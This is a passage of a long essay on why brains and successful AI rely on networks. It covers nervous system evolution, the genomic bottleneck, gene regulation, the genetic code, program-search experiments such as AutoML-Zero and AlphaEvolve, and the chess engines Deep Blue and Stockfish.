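| Learning | adjustable connections let an animal adapt during its life | animals that learn little have less use for networks |

### Older parts and larger bodies

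Behaviour is older than neurons. Paramecia, which are single cells, navigate without neurons, and sponges contract without them. According to *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function*, such actions rely on ion channels, which let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and on chemical signals between cells. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) add in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that most of the machinery vital to nerve cells existed before nervous systems did. The single-celled *Stentor* even learns a little, since it stops reacting to a repeated stimulus. The main prediction of the ancestry explanation is therefore correct.

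These old parts gained a new use as animals grew larger. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule crosses a cell 10 micrometres wide in about a tenth of a second, but takes more than a day to diffuse one centimetre. A nerve fibre carries a signal one centimetre in a fraction of a second. Barron and colleagues think nerve nets evolved because larger animals needed faster coordination. The hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish, has a nerve net but no brain. One group of its neurons makes the body thinner, another pulls it into a ball, and a third stretches it in response to light.

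Animals think with cells that exchange signals because they inherited such cells from their ancestors. It is less clear why those cells never formed something like a computer's processor, in which a few specialised parts carry out stored instructions. The natural explanation is that no series of small, useful changes led from signalling cells to a processor, which would make the absence of processors a result of how evolution searches.

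### From nerve nets to brains

Barron and colleagues describe five transitions in the organisation of nervous systems. Animals without neurons acquired diffuse nets like the hydra's. Some nets became centralised, with a brain that receives signals from the senses and sends commands to the body. Insect brains added feedback loops, in which a signal can keep circulating and serve as working memory. Vertebrates and cephalopods (the octopus and its relatives) acquired many parallel loops that influence one another. Finally, human brains became able to represent and change their own flow of control, much as a computer program can rewrite its own code.

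Each change could have spread because it did an existing job with fewer resources. Linking 20 organs directly to one another takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connections, but linking them all through one centre takes only 20. Feedback reduces the number of cells needed, because the same neurons can process a signal repeatedly. Such reductions matter because the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. Each new arrangement then made possible further abilities that had played no part in its origin.

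The weaker evolutionary claim depends on a history of this kind, in which a design spreads for a mundane reason and later turns out to be a good starting point. Barron and colleagues present their account as a "how possibly" explanation, because brains don't fossilise. Their account also compares networks only with other networks, so it can't show whether a lineage with some other kind of controller would have stopped improving.

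### Slow cells and dying cells

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard gave the classic version of the hardware explanation. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people recognise a picture in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that leaves time for about 100 steps in sequence. A processor running at 3 billion cycles per second completes 1.5 billion cycles in the same time. The brain can recognise a picture in so few steps only if very many neurons work at once.

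The limit shows that brains must be parallel, but not that they must be networks of weighted connections. Finding the largest of a million numbers takes 999,999 comparisons if they are done one after another. Enough simple devices comparing the numbers in pairs can do it in 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of candidates. Every device follows the explicit rule "keep the larger", and none needs an adjustable weight.

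Robustness also explains only part of why nervous systems evolved. A network that spreads information across many neurons can lose some of them and still work, though less well, which is a plausible reason to spread it. But Barron and colleagues point out that centralised nervous systems are far more vulnerable to catastrophic damage than diffuse ones. If protection against injury had been the main pressure, the several lineages that evolved brains should have kept their nerve nets.

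### The genomic bottleneck

Each of the 3 billion base pairs in the human genome is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Naming the target of one connection among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. A full list of targets for the brain's 100 trillion synapses would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes, without any information about the strength of each connection. The genome is too small by a factor of about 600,000, even if every letter of it described the brain.

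In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Anthony Zador (2019) uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between how much information a genome can hold and how much it would take to specify every connection in a brain. He puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own figures give. A genome can work within this limit by encoding rules. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Brains also seem to reuse parts, and *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how an extra copy of a module can take on a new function. Evolution could not set the weights of a human brain one by one, so it searched over rules for wiring and learning.

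Zador suspects that the small genome may be an advantage, because short rules tend to be general. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so human ancestors could have carried much more DNA. Even a genome 40 times larger than ours would be about 15,000 times too small to hold a full list of the brain's wiring.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a problem for the compact-genome explanation. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing the target of every synapse, at 9 bits each, would take about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. The worm has a network even though the size of its genome did not force it to. Compactness may explain why large brains are repetitive, but the first nervous systems were probably small.

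In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether short rules can produce a working network. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 numbers, represented the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to its weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. The final rebuilt network recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome about 1,000 times smaller than the network, it still recognised 79%.

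These ratios are far from 600,000. The researchers used gradient descent at both levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether blind search would have found such a genome. The rules were also less general than we would expect from Zador's idea. The genome for digits did not help with pictures of clothing, although one trained on photographs sped up learning to read house numbers.

The bottleneck complicates the argument from search. Mutations changed the genome, a string of discrete letters that looks more like code than like a table of weights. Any small improvement to a brain had to come through development, for instance when a mutation led cells to make slightly more of a protein that guides growing nerve fibres.

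### Learning within a lifetime

Zador argues that evolution favours innate ability wherever it is good enough. If two species reach the same adult level of performance, but one starts at 98% of that level at birth and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second. Spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another deer mouse species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Evolution favours learning when the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up, or when learners end up performing better.

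*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that takes the opposite view, argues that almost every significant mental skill is learned and that only a few simple circuits are built in. Its best evidence is an experiment in which surgeons redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well. The experiment shows how flexible the cortex is, but ferrets are mammals, and most animals have no cortex.

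Spiders and insects rely heavily on innate behaviour and still have neural networks, so the value of learning can't be the only reason why animals have them. It may, however, explain why connections became so easy to adjust. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning made an otherwise hopeless search feasible, and lineages with adjustable connections may have gained this advantage later. Barron and colleagues likewise treat new forms of learning as a reason why each type of brain persisted, but attribute its origin to other causes.

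### Byrnes on evolution and AI

Comparing evolution with the training of an AI system may be misleading if evolution found rules for learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In the comparison he rejects, people write an "outer" algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches for an "inner" one, as evolution found the brain. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people can't say how the inner one operates. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself and can think without the search continuing. Byrnes doubts that anyone will build AGI in a way that fits all three parts of this description.

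He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning with training, and an adult's thinking with the trained network. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. His main argument is that automated search suits algorithms such as image classifiers, but not learning algorithms. Each run of an image classifier takes little computation, so a search can run it millions of times, and the classifier is too complicated for people to write. One trial of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and its principles are simple enough for people to work out. He adds that people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, just as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves.

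Some defenders of the analogy reply that they don't use it in the way Byrnes criticizes. They cite evolution because it selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things, which illustrates how training could go wrong whoever wrote the learning algorithm. Others dispute his facts, pointing out that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, though nobody had programmed that ability. They also think aircraft are a poor precedent, because aircraft design never depended on enormous automated searches, as machine learning already does. Byrnes answers that a model learning from its prompt can't keep building new ideas on other new ideas indefinitely, whereas people can because their synapses change.

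The two sides seem to be right about different parts of an intelligent system. Engineers understand gradient descent and can write it in a few lines, whereas evolution had to find the brain's learning rules blindly. For the argument from search, this means that one part, the method of learning, already exists in AI as a readable program. The comparison with evolution holds up better for the abilities that training produces.

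### Whether neurons evolved twice

Neurons may have evolved a second time in comb jellies, transparent marine predators that swim with rows of beating hairs. If so, evolution produced neural networks twice. For more than a century, most zoologists thought that sponges, which have no neurons, were the first branch of the animal family tree. In 2008, a genetic study by Casey Dunn and colleagues put comb jellies there instead. If that placement is right, either neurons evolved separately in comb jellies, or the common ancestor of all animals had them and sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat animals without nerves) lost them.

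Biologists still dispute the order of the branches. Darrin Schultz and colleagues reported in *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (2023) that comb jellies share arrangements of genes on their chromosomes with single-celled relatives of animals, while sponges share later arrangements with other animals. In *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* (2025), Richard Copley questioned whether the pattern was statistically significant. A paper by Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King supported sponges as the first branch in November 2025. According to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?*, the two wrote in January 2026 that they intended to retract it, after Dunn and others found technical errors. Dunn says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

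The nerve cells themselves provide separate evidence. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, reconstructed part of a young comb jelly from electron-microscope images. Five neurons in its nerve net shared one continuous membrane, with no synapses between them. The net did have synapses with other cells, including those that drive its beating hairs. Moroz and Romanova (2023), in *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, argue that existing data don't support a single origin of neurons. Burkhardt and colleagues are more cautious, because heavily modified old parts can be hard to tell from new ones.

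If nervous systems evolved twice, that would be only weak evidence for the search explanation. Both lineages would have started with the same ion channels and the same need to coordinate a larger body, so their shared ancestry would predict a similar outcome. The difference between the two kinds of nerve net may be more informative. In most animals, the synapses between neurons act as the adjustable weights. If the comb jelly's fused net has nothing equivalent, then these animals hunt and swim using something that only partly fits the definition of a network.

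### Networks without neurons

Every living cell contains a control system that works without neurons. Many genes produce proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, and the strength of each effect acts much like a weight in a neural network. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, makes large amounts of the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. That rule would fit on one line of code, but in the cell it depends on how tightly several molecules bind to DNA and to one another.

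Gene regulation is the best evidence for the search explanation, because it relies on a network that evolved without neurons or a large body. The evidence isn't decisive, though. Proteins bind to many molecules with varying strength, so chemistry would supply weighted interactions even if they were hard to improve.

The computer scientist Richard Watson and colleagues went further and treated evolution itself as a kind of learning. In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014), they simulated gene networks whose connections could mutate. Selection changed the connections much as Hebb's rule changes synapses, strengthening links between units that are active together. An invented example with two traits, x and y, shows why:

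x = p + b·q  
y = q + b·p

Here p and q are the direct effects of two genes, and b is the effect each gene has on the other's trait. Suppose the environment sometimes favours high values of both traits and sometimes low values of both, each time for long enough that p and q evolve to match. A mutation that raises p helps in the first environment and harms in the second, but a mutation that raises b helps in both because it pushes both traits further in their current direction. So b tends to grow.

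Suppose b has reached 2, p is −1 and q is −0.2, so both traits are negative. If a single mutation changes p to 1, x becomes 0.6 and y becomes 1.8. With b at 0, the same mutation would have left y at −0.2. The gene network has stored the association between these traits, so one random mutation now produces a change that would otherwise have needed two.

Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can in this way become better at producing useful variation, without foresight, as long as new conditions resemble old ones. If they are right, networks have an advantage beyond tolerating mutations, because selection can also improve the mutations' effects. The simulations show that this can happen, but we don't yet know how much of it has happened in nature.

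### The genetic code

The genetic code is the strongest counterexample to the idea that blind search produces only networks. Cells read the four letters of DNA in groups of three. Of the 64 possible triplets, 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids, and three mean "stop". Small adaptor molecules connect each triplet to its amino acid, and a cell with different adaptors would match the same triplet to a different amino acid. The triplets are therefore much like symbols. They keep their meaning from one gene to the next, and a protein's structure depends on which ones appear and in what order.

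The code can also be as brittle as a program. Deleting one letter shifts the boundaries of all the later triplets, just as "THE OLD DOG SAT" becomes "THO LDD OGS AT" without its first E. Replacing a letter is much safer. The 61 triplets that code for amino acids have 549 possible single-letter replacements. Of these, 134 (about 24%) leave the amino acid unchanged, 392 substitute another one, and 23 produce a "stop". Many of the substitutes are chemically similar to the original. In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998), Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives and found only one that limited the damage from errors better.

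So blind search can produce a discrete, rule-like system, such as the genetic code, and build on it for billions of years. This refutes the strict version of the search claim but fits the milder premise that search needs neutrality and locality, because the code has both. Someone who thinks networks are special can fairly reply that the code stores and translates information but doesn't perceive or decide anything. Also, since life came to depend on the code, evolution has mostly changed genes and hardly altered the code itself, because a new meaning for one triplet would change thousands of proteins at once.

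### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All six explanations fit the fact that intelligent animals have large brains made of many connected neurons, so more such examples can't decide between them. Small and unusual cases are more useful. The roundworm counts against genome size as the original reason for networks, and spiders count against learning as the only one. Gene regulation favours search over an explanation that begins with neurons, but the genetic code limits how much anyone can claim for search.

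The most direct test of the search explanation would be to make many random mutations in genes that affect the brain and measure how much each one changes behaviour. If the explanation is right, many mutations should change behaviour slightly and relatively few should be disastrous. But that result would show only that brains are easy to improve. To show that they are easier to improve than programs, researchers would need a similar measurement for programs that do comparable work, and no animal has evolved to run on such a program.

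## What happens when search is run over programs

If search can succeed only among networks, every search over code should fail. Researchers have run many such searches, using methods that range from trying every program in a fixed order to having a language model write each change. These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need and how long a program they can find.

### Trying every program

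*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the blindest method with a trick. Someone who has two algorithms for a problem and doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin extended the idea to all possible programs. Since there are infinitely many, they can't have equal shares of the time, so a program of l bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ.

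*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how an ordinary computer can do this in rounds. A round with a budget of t steps runs each program of length l, up to log₂ t bits, for t · 2⁻ˡ steps, shortest programs first. The next round doubles the budget. The search has to check every output, so the method is useful only when checking an answer is quick, according to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

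If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1, so a round takes no more than its budget of t steps. A program of l bits that needs s steps will finish in the first round whose budget is at least 2ˡ · s. Since the budget doubles each round, all the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 · 2ˡ · s steps in total.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that Levin search's slowdown factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the best program takes time proportional to n², so does Levin search, even without any prior information about the problem. But the factor doubles with each additional bit of program length. The table assumes a program that runs for 1,000 steps on a computer that performs a billion steps per second, and it ignores the factor of up to four.

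| Program length | Slowdown factor | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last figure is about three million times the age of the universe. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could find programs only 20 bits longer.

Levin search gets no help from partial success, since a program with nine right answers out of ten counts for no more than one that crashes. Evolutionary search does use partial success, but how much this helps depends on how many parts of a program have to change together before the score improves. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, calls this number the coupling width and proves that the worst-case cost of any search guided only by scores grows exponentially with it. One of his examples has a simple formula. If a program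 has k unknown two-way choices, and the score rises only when a block of κ of them is right, the best possible search needs on average

1 + (k/κ) · (2^κ − 1)/2

tests. With 20 choices, the cost is:

| Choices that must be right together | Average number of programs tested |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 524,000 |

The programs in all four rows are the same length. Levin's table therefore overstates how hard it is to find programs that can be improved piece by piece, though it is accurate for other programs.

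### Breeding programs

Genetic programming, which John Koza of Stanford popularised around 1990, applies variation and selection to code. It usually represents a program as a tree of operations and makes new programs by swapping branches between two parent programs or changing a branch at random.

Suppose the goal is a formula that fits data generated by x² + x + 1. One parent is x · x + 3 and the other is (x + 1) · 2. Swapping the branch "3" with the branch "x + 1" produces two children, x · x + (x + 1), which is correct, and 3 · 2, which is useless. Both are valid formulas because the swap moves whole branches.

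*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method has been used successfully to fit formulas to data, solve scheduling problems, and make some discoveries in science and algorithm design. Hillis's evolved sorting programs belong to the same tradition. Long programs are much harder to evolve. A branch that is useful in one program is often useless in another, and evolved programs tend to accumulate code that has no effect. *AlphaEvolve* adds that people have to design the mutations by hand, which is difficult and can leave out important properties of the subject.

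### A learning rule in 35 bits

Evolution can also search for a way of learning. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, fixed the form of some very small networks, with a single layer of weights, and evolved the formula that changed the weights. The formula could use the activity a of the input unit, the activity o of the output unit, the correct output t and the current weight w:

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

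A genome of 35 bits specified the 11 constants. To score a genome, Chalmers used its formula to train a network, starting from random weights, on each of 20 simple classification tasks, and measured how well the networks did after ten passes through the examples. A population of 40 genomes evolved for 1,000 generations.

In about 20% of runs, evolution found the delta rule, a standard method that people had known since 1960. With k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and all the other constants at 0, the formula becomes

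Δw = 8a(t − o)

so a weight changes only if its input was active and the output was wrong. Over ten runs, the best rules had an average score of 92.3%, where 50% is chance. They scored 91.9% on tasks that had played no part in their evolution. When Chalmers used just one task, the evolved rules did well on it but scored 53% on others. It took about ten tasks to produce rules that worked in general.

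The choice of formula gave even random guessing a chance of finding the delta rule. Of the 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) possible genomes, some 23,000 encode a version of the rule, because the learning rate can vary and each zero has two codes. A run tests at most 40,000 genomes. That many random guesses would include the delta rule about 3% of the time, and evolution improved those odds roughly sevenfold. Chalmers admitted that he had chosen a form of equation that allowed the delta rule. He expected that evolving backpropagation in the same way would require either a very complex code or one rigged in advance to permit it.

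### AutoML-Zero

Thirty years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched a much less restricted space. Each candidate was a program with three parts. Setup prepared the memory, Predict calculated an answer, and Learn received the correct answer and could change the memory. Programs could use 65 operations, all of them mathematics that people typically learn by the end of high school, with no derivatives or ready-made machine-learning methods. Evolution could add or remove an instruction, change what an instruction read or wrote, or replace one of the three parts with random code.

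Good programs were extremely rare, even for fitting a straight-line relationship. Even with the search restricted to the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method on that task. Evolutionary search found these programs five times as efficiently as random search. Its advantage grew on harder problems, and random search found no good programs for curved relationships.

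Evolution also solved those tasks. When all the data came from one small network, the evolved program contained that network's weights. When the data came from up to 100 different networks, no fixed weights would work for all of them, and evolution found a 14-instruction program that trains a two-layer network by gradient descent. As in Chalmers's experiment, varying the tasks led evolution to a method of learning instead of a fixed answer. The program's update to the second layer depends on which hidden units were on but not on how strongly they were on, so it only approximates backpropagation. This small flaw suggests that nobody planted the program.

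This result is weaker evidence of a natural tendency toward networks than it may seem. In that experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only operations that occur in two-layer networks, fixed the length of the programs in advance and used data that networks had produced. One instruction multiplied a matrix by a vector, which is most of what a layer does. Another was a step function, which is the slope of the hidden units' response. The search still had to find the right order and connections for these parts, but they were already close to a network.

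A second experiment is better evidence. It used real images, and its programs started empty, could grow to any length, and could choose from up to 58 operations in each of their main parts. The search ran on 10,000 processes for five days. If each process kept up the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, the search covered between 9 and 43 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a two-layer network on new pairs of image classes. The best program got 84.1% right on the original images, compared with 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. The best program added noise to its inputs, passed products of them through a matrix of weights, and improved the weights with gradients.

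A blind search over code, without data from networks, still arrived at adjustable weights and gradient descent. The choice of operations may again explain part of this. Programs worked on numbers, vectors and matrices, and had no loops or callable functions, so it would have been hard for evolution to find a program that examines cases one after another or builds up a list of rules. The tasks also suited networks, because similar images usually belong to the same class. A search that allowed loops and lists, and tested programs on logic puzzles, might have produced a quite different kind of program.

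The evolved programs were hard to read. Real and colleagues had to remove redundant instructions and then delete pieces one by one to see which mattered. Some calculations had nothing to do with the learning rate but happened to produce a good value for it.

### Language models as a source of mutations

In these experiments, nothing about a program influenced which mutation came next. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, published in Nature in 2023 by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, which instead used a language model to write variations on its best programs. Its best-known result concerned cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three points in a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496. A person had already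 written the part that adds points one at a time and guarantees a valid set, so the search only had to find the short function that determines which point to try next.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole files of code. According to Novikov and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it one or more scores.
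2. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with some others as inspiration.
3. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, together with any advice from the person.
4. A language model responds with specific edits, each naming a piece of code and its replacement.
5. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad programs early.
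6. It stores the new program and its scores, and returns to step 2.

The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices needs 4³ = 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications rather than 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when large matrices are divided into smaller ones. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method needs 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, while Strassen's needs 49⁵, or about 282 million.

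Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in 56 years. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) reworks the method to use only rational numbers and notes that someone had announced a similar result before.

To find the 48-step method, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It improved that program over 15 mutations, for example by adding noise and by rewarding values close to whole numbers or halves, and the improved program then found the method. The lowest level of the search therefore relied heavily on gradient descent, which here adjusted the coefficients of an algorithm, not the weights of a neural network.

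Another result is a good example of a readable product. Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each new job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of both, the score is −3. If it would take half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The last two terms favour machines where the job uses both resources equally, so that neither is left over without the other. Google found that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. Its engineers preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because they could understand and debug it.

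### How much the language model contributes

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it for several. They explain that it can be easier to search for a program that constructs an object than for the object itself. Many excellent mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the countless mediocre ones on which an ordinary search gets stuck may have none. Many different programs can also construct the same object, and this redundancy helps evolution.

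The language model's knowledge makes the mutations much better. Georgiev and colleagues describe them as edits that follow the grammar of the code and the logic of the parent program, "not random character flips." *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes this to the huge amount of code and mathematics in the model's training data. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But a mixture of models sometimes did better than the strongest alone, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

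| Method | Source of new programs | Programs tried | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | fixed order | about 2ˡ | l bits |
| Evolved learning rules | random changes and mating | up to 40,000 per run | 35 bits |
| AutoML-Zero | random changes | trillions | a short learning program |
| FunSearch | small language model | millions | 10 to 20 lines |
| AlphaEvolve | stronger language models | thousands | up to hundreds of lines |

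The tasks in the table differ too much to show exactly how much better mutations help, but as the mutations improved, searches found longer programs in fewer attempts. Selection still matters, because AlphaEvolve's results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues repeatedly gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model. They did not test random mutations without a language model, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

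*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can use freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method evidently doesn't depend on Google's models, though it still requires a language model.

Two program searches on the ARC-AGI puzzles also started with a great deal of knowledge, in one case written by hand and in the other learned from data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A search can test candidate programs on these pairs and keep those that reproduce all of them. The winner of a 2020 contest combined hand-written grid operations by brute force and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In 2024, a system that had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for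 each puzzle solved about half of a public set. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the puzzle sets were different.

### Whether the knowledge has to be in a network

Like the genetic code, these results refute the strict version of the search claim. They are harder to interpret as evidence about whether intelligence needs networks, because in the most successful searches over code, a trained network chose the changes.

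Someone who believes intelligence needs networks can argue that program search still relies on them, now to choose changes to programs. Program search improves real software when a network guides it, but without one it takes a lot of computation to find small programs. The network also learned to choose changes through gradient descent on its weights, so the hard part of the search was over networks and happened before the search over programs began.

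One view is that a search needs only knowledge of which changes are likely to help, and that a trained network is just the best available store of it. Silva's work supports this in theory. He proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of programs left to test. For a 100-bit program, 60 bits of relevant knowledge would leave about 2⁴⁰ candidates in the worst case, which a computer could test in 18 minutes at a billion per second. The proof does not require the knowledge to be stored in a network. But its conditions are narrow. They require, for example, that only one program produces the right output and that the score reveals only whether a candidate is exactly right.

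Silva also built a search engine without any trained model. It tests some fixed families of programs against a sequence, and for other families it works out how the instructions must connect before running them. It found short programs that also predicted the next terms for 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata (simple rules that update rows of cells). Without duplicates, it solved 606 of 2,095, or 29%. It found a 74.5-bit program for the central column of Rule 30, a famously irregular automaton. Trying all programs up to that length would take about 850,000 years at a billion per second. Explicit knowledge can therefore replace a vast amount of search, at least for small programs.

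Supporters of networks could reply that Silva's knowledge came from his brain, which is a network. But that is true of everything people have designed, so if it counts, no experiment could show that networks are unnecessary. A more interesting version of their claim is that only a trained network can hold enough knowledge about code to guide a search for long programs. Researchers could test this by replacing AlphaEvolve's language model with a large set of explicit rules for useful edits and giving both versions the same number of attempts. I expect the rules would do much worse today, but mainly because nobody has written good enough ones, so the result wouldn't show whether anyone could.

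### From short algorithms to general intelligence

Better algorithms for matrices and scheduling are also far from a program that thinks. Each of these searches needed an automatic score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score rises smoothly as programs improve, and sometimes struggles when it doesn't. Even in mathematics, where checking is often easy, writing a good evaluator can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A score for general intelligence would have to cover a very wide range of tasks.

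The length of the program is another obstacle. AlphaEvolve changes up to hundreds of lines, whereas Hillis's rough estimate for an intelligent machine is about three million. A search could avoid most of that length by looking for a method of learning, as Chalmers and AutoML-Zero did, and letting the program learn the rest from experience. But AutoML-Zero's 14 instructions can't classify anything until training has set their weights, which form a neural network.

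## Whether people could write the program directly

The argument from search implies that people who understood intelligence could write it as a program. Nobody understands intelligence that well yet, but engineers have tried to write parts of it by hand. They succeeded with chess and had much more trouble with common sense.

### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describe in *Deep Blue* (2001) how it looked ahead through possible moves and replies and scored each position it reached. It used alpha-beta search, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is worse than another already examined. In longer searches, its 480 special chips examined an average of 126 million positions per second. Although Deep Blue searched for good moves during the game, it is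 still an example of direct engineering because nobody searched for its design.

The score of a position was the sum of values for about 8,000 features, most of which the team had chosen and tuned by hand. One table, for example, gave the value of rooks on a file (a column of the board). The value depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities), how well the enemy blocked or guarded it (4), whether a friendly pawn stood on it (2), how many rooks had no friendly pawn in front of them (3) and how close the file was to the centre (4). The table therefore had 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 values. A rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn got about half the value it would get on an unblocked file, and this rule mattered a great deal in the second game.

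Being able to read their own program helped the designers. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, the team spent most of its time on the evaluation, increasing the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features corrected weaknesses that had shown up against Kasparov. Some of the work was automated. An automated tool showed that the team had undervalued pawns sheltering a king, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced the openings.

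Deep Blue shows that people who understand a task can write a program for it without searching for a design, at least for a game with exact rules. Its designers had to understand chess, but not how Kasparov chose his moves. Deep Blue is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because it could only play chess.

### A network takes over part of Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program, allows a more direct comparison of hand-written and learned judgement, because its developers replaced the evaluation and kept the search. Until 2020, it scored positions with a function of chess concepts that experts had written by hand. On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network as an alternative, which they described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The network was trained on the scores that searches had given to millions of positions. It is fast enough for an ordinary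 processor because the program recalculates only part of it after a typical move.

In 60,000 test games against the old version, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A score of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with more processing power and more time, the lead was 89 points. The new version, with the network, achieved this even though it examined about half as many positions per second (Copeland, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*).

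Later networks were better still. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, which puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind, for an expected score of 19%. The developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. They explained in Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* that it made up about a quarter of the code but added only about 2 points, because by then the program used it only when one side was far ahead. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, has a second, smaller network for those positions.

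The network beat a hand-written function that the developers believed was probably the best of its kind. But the result shows only that hand-written judgement was worse than learned judgement. It was still good enough for very strong chess, as Deep Blue had demonstrated. The first networks presumably also learned something from the experts' work, if the searches that produced their training scores used the hand-written function.

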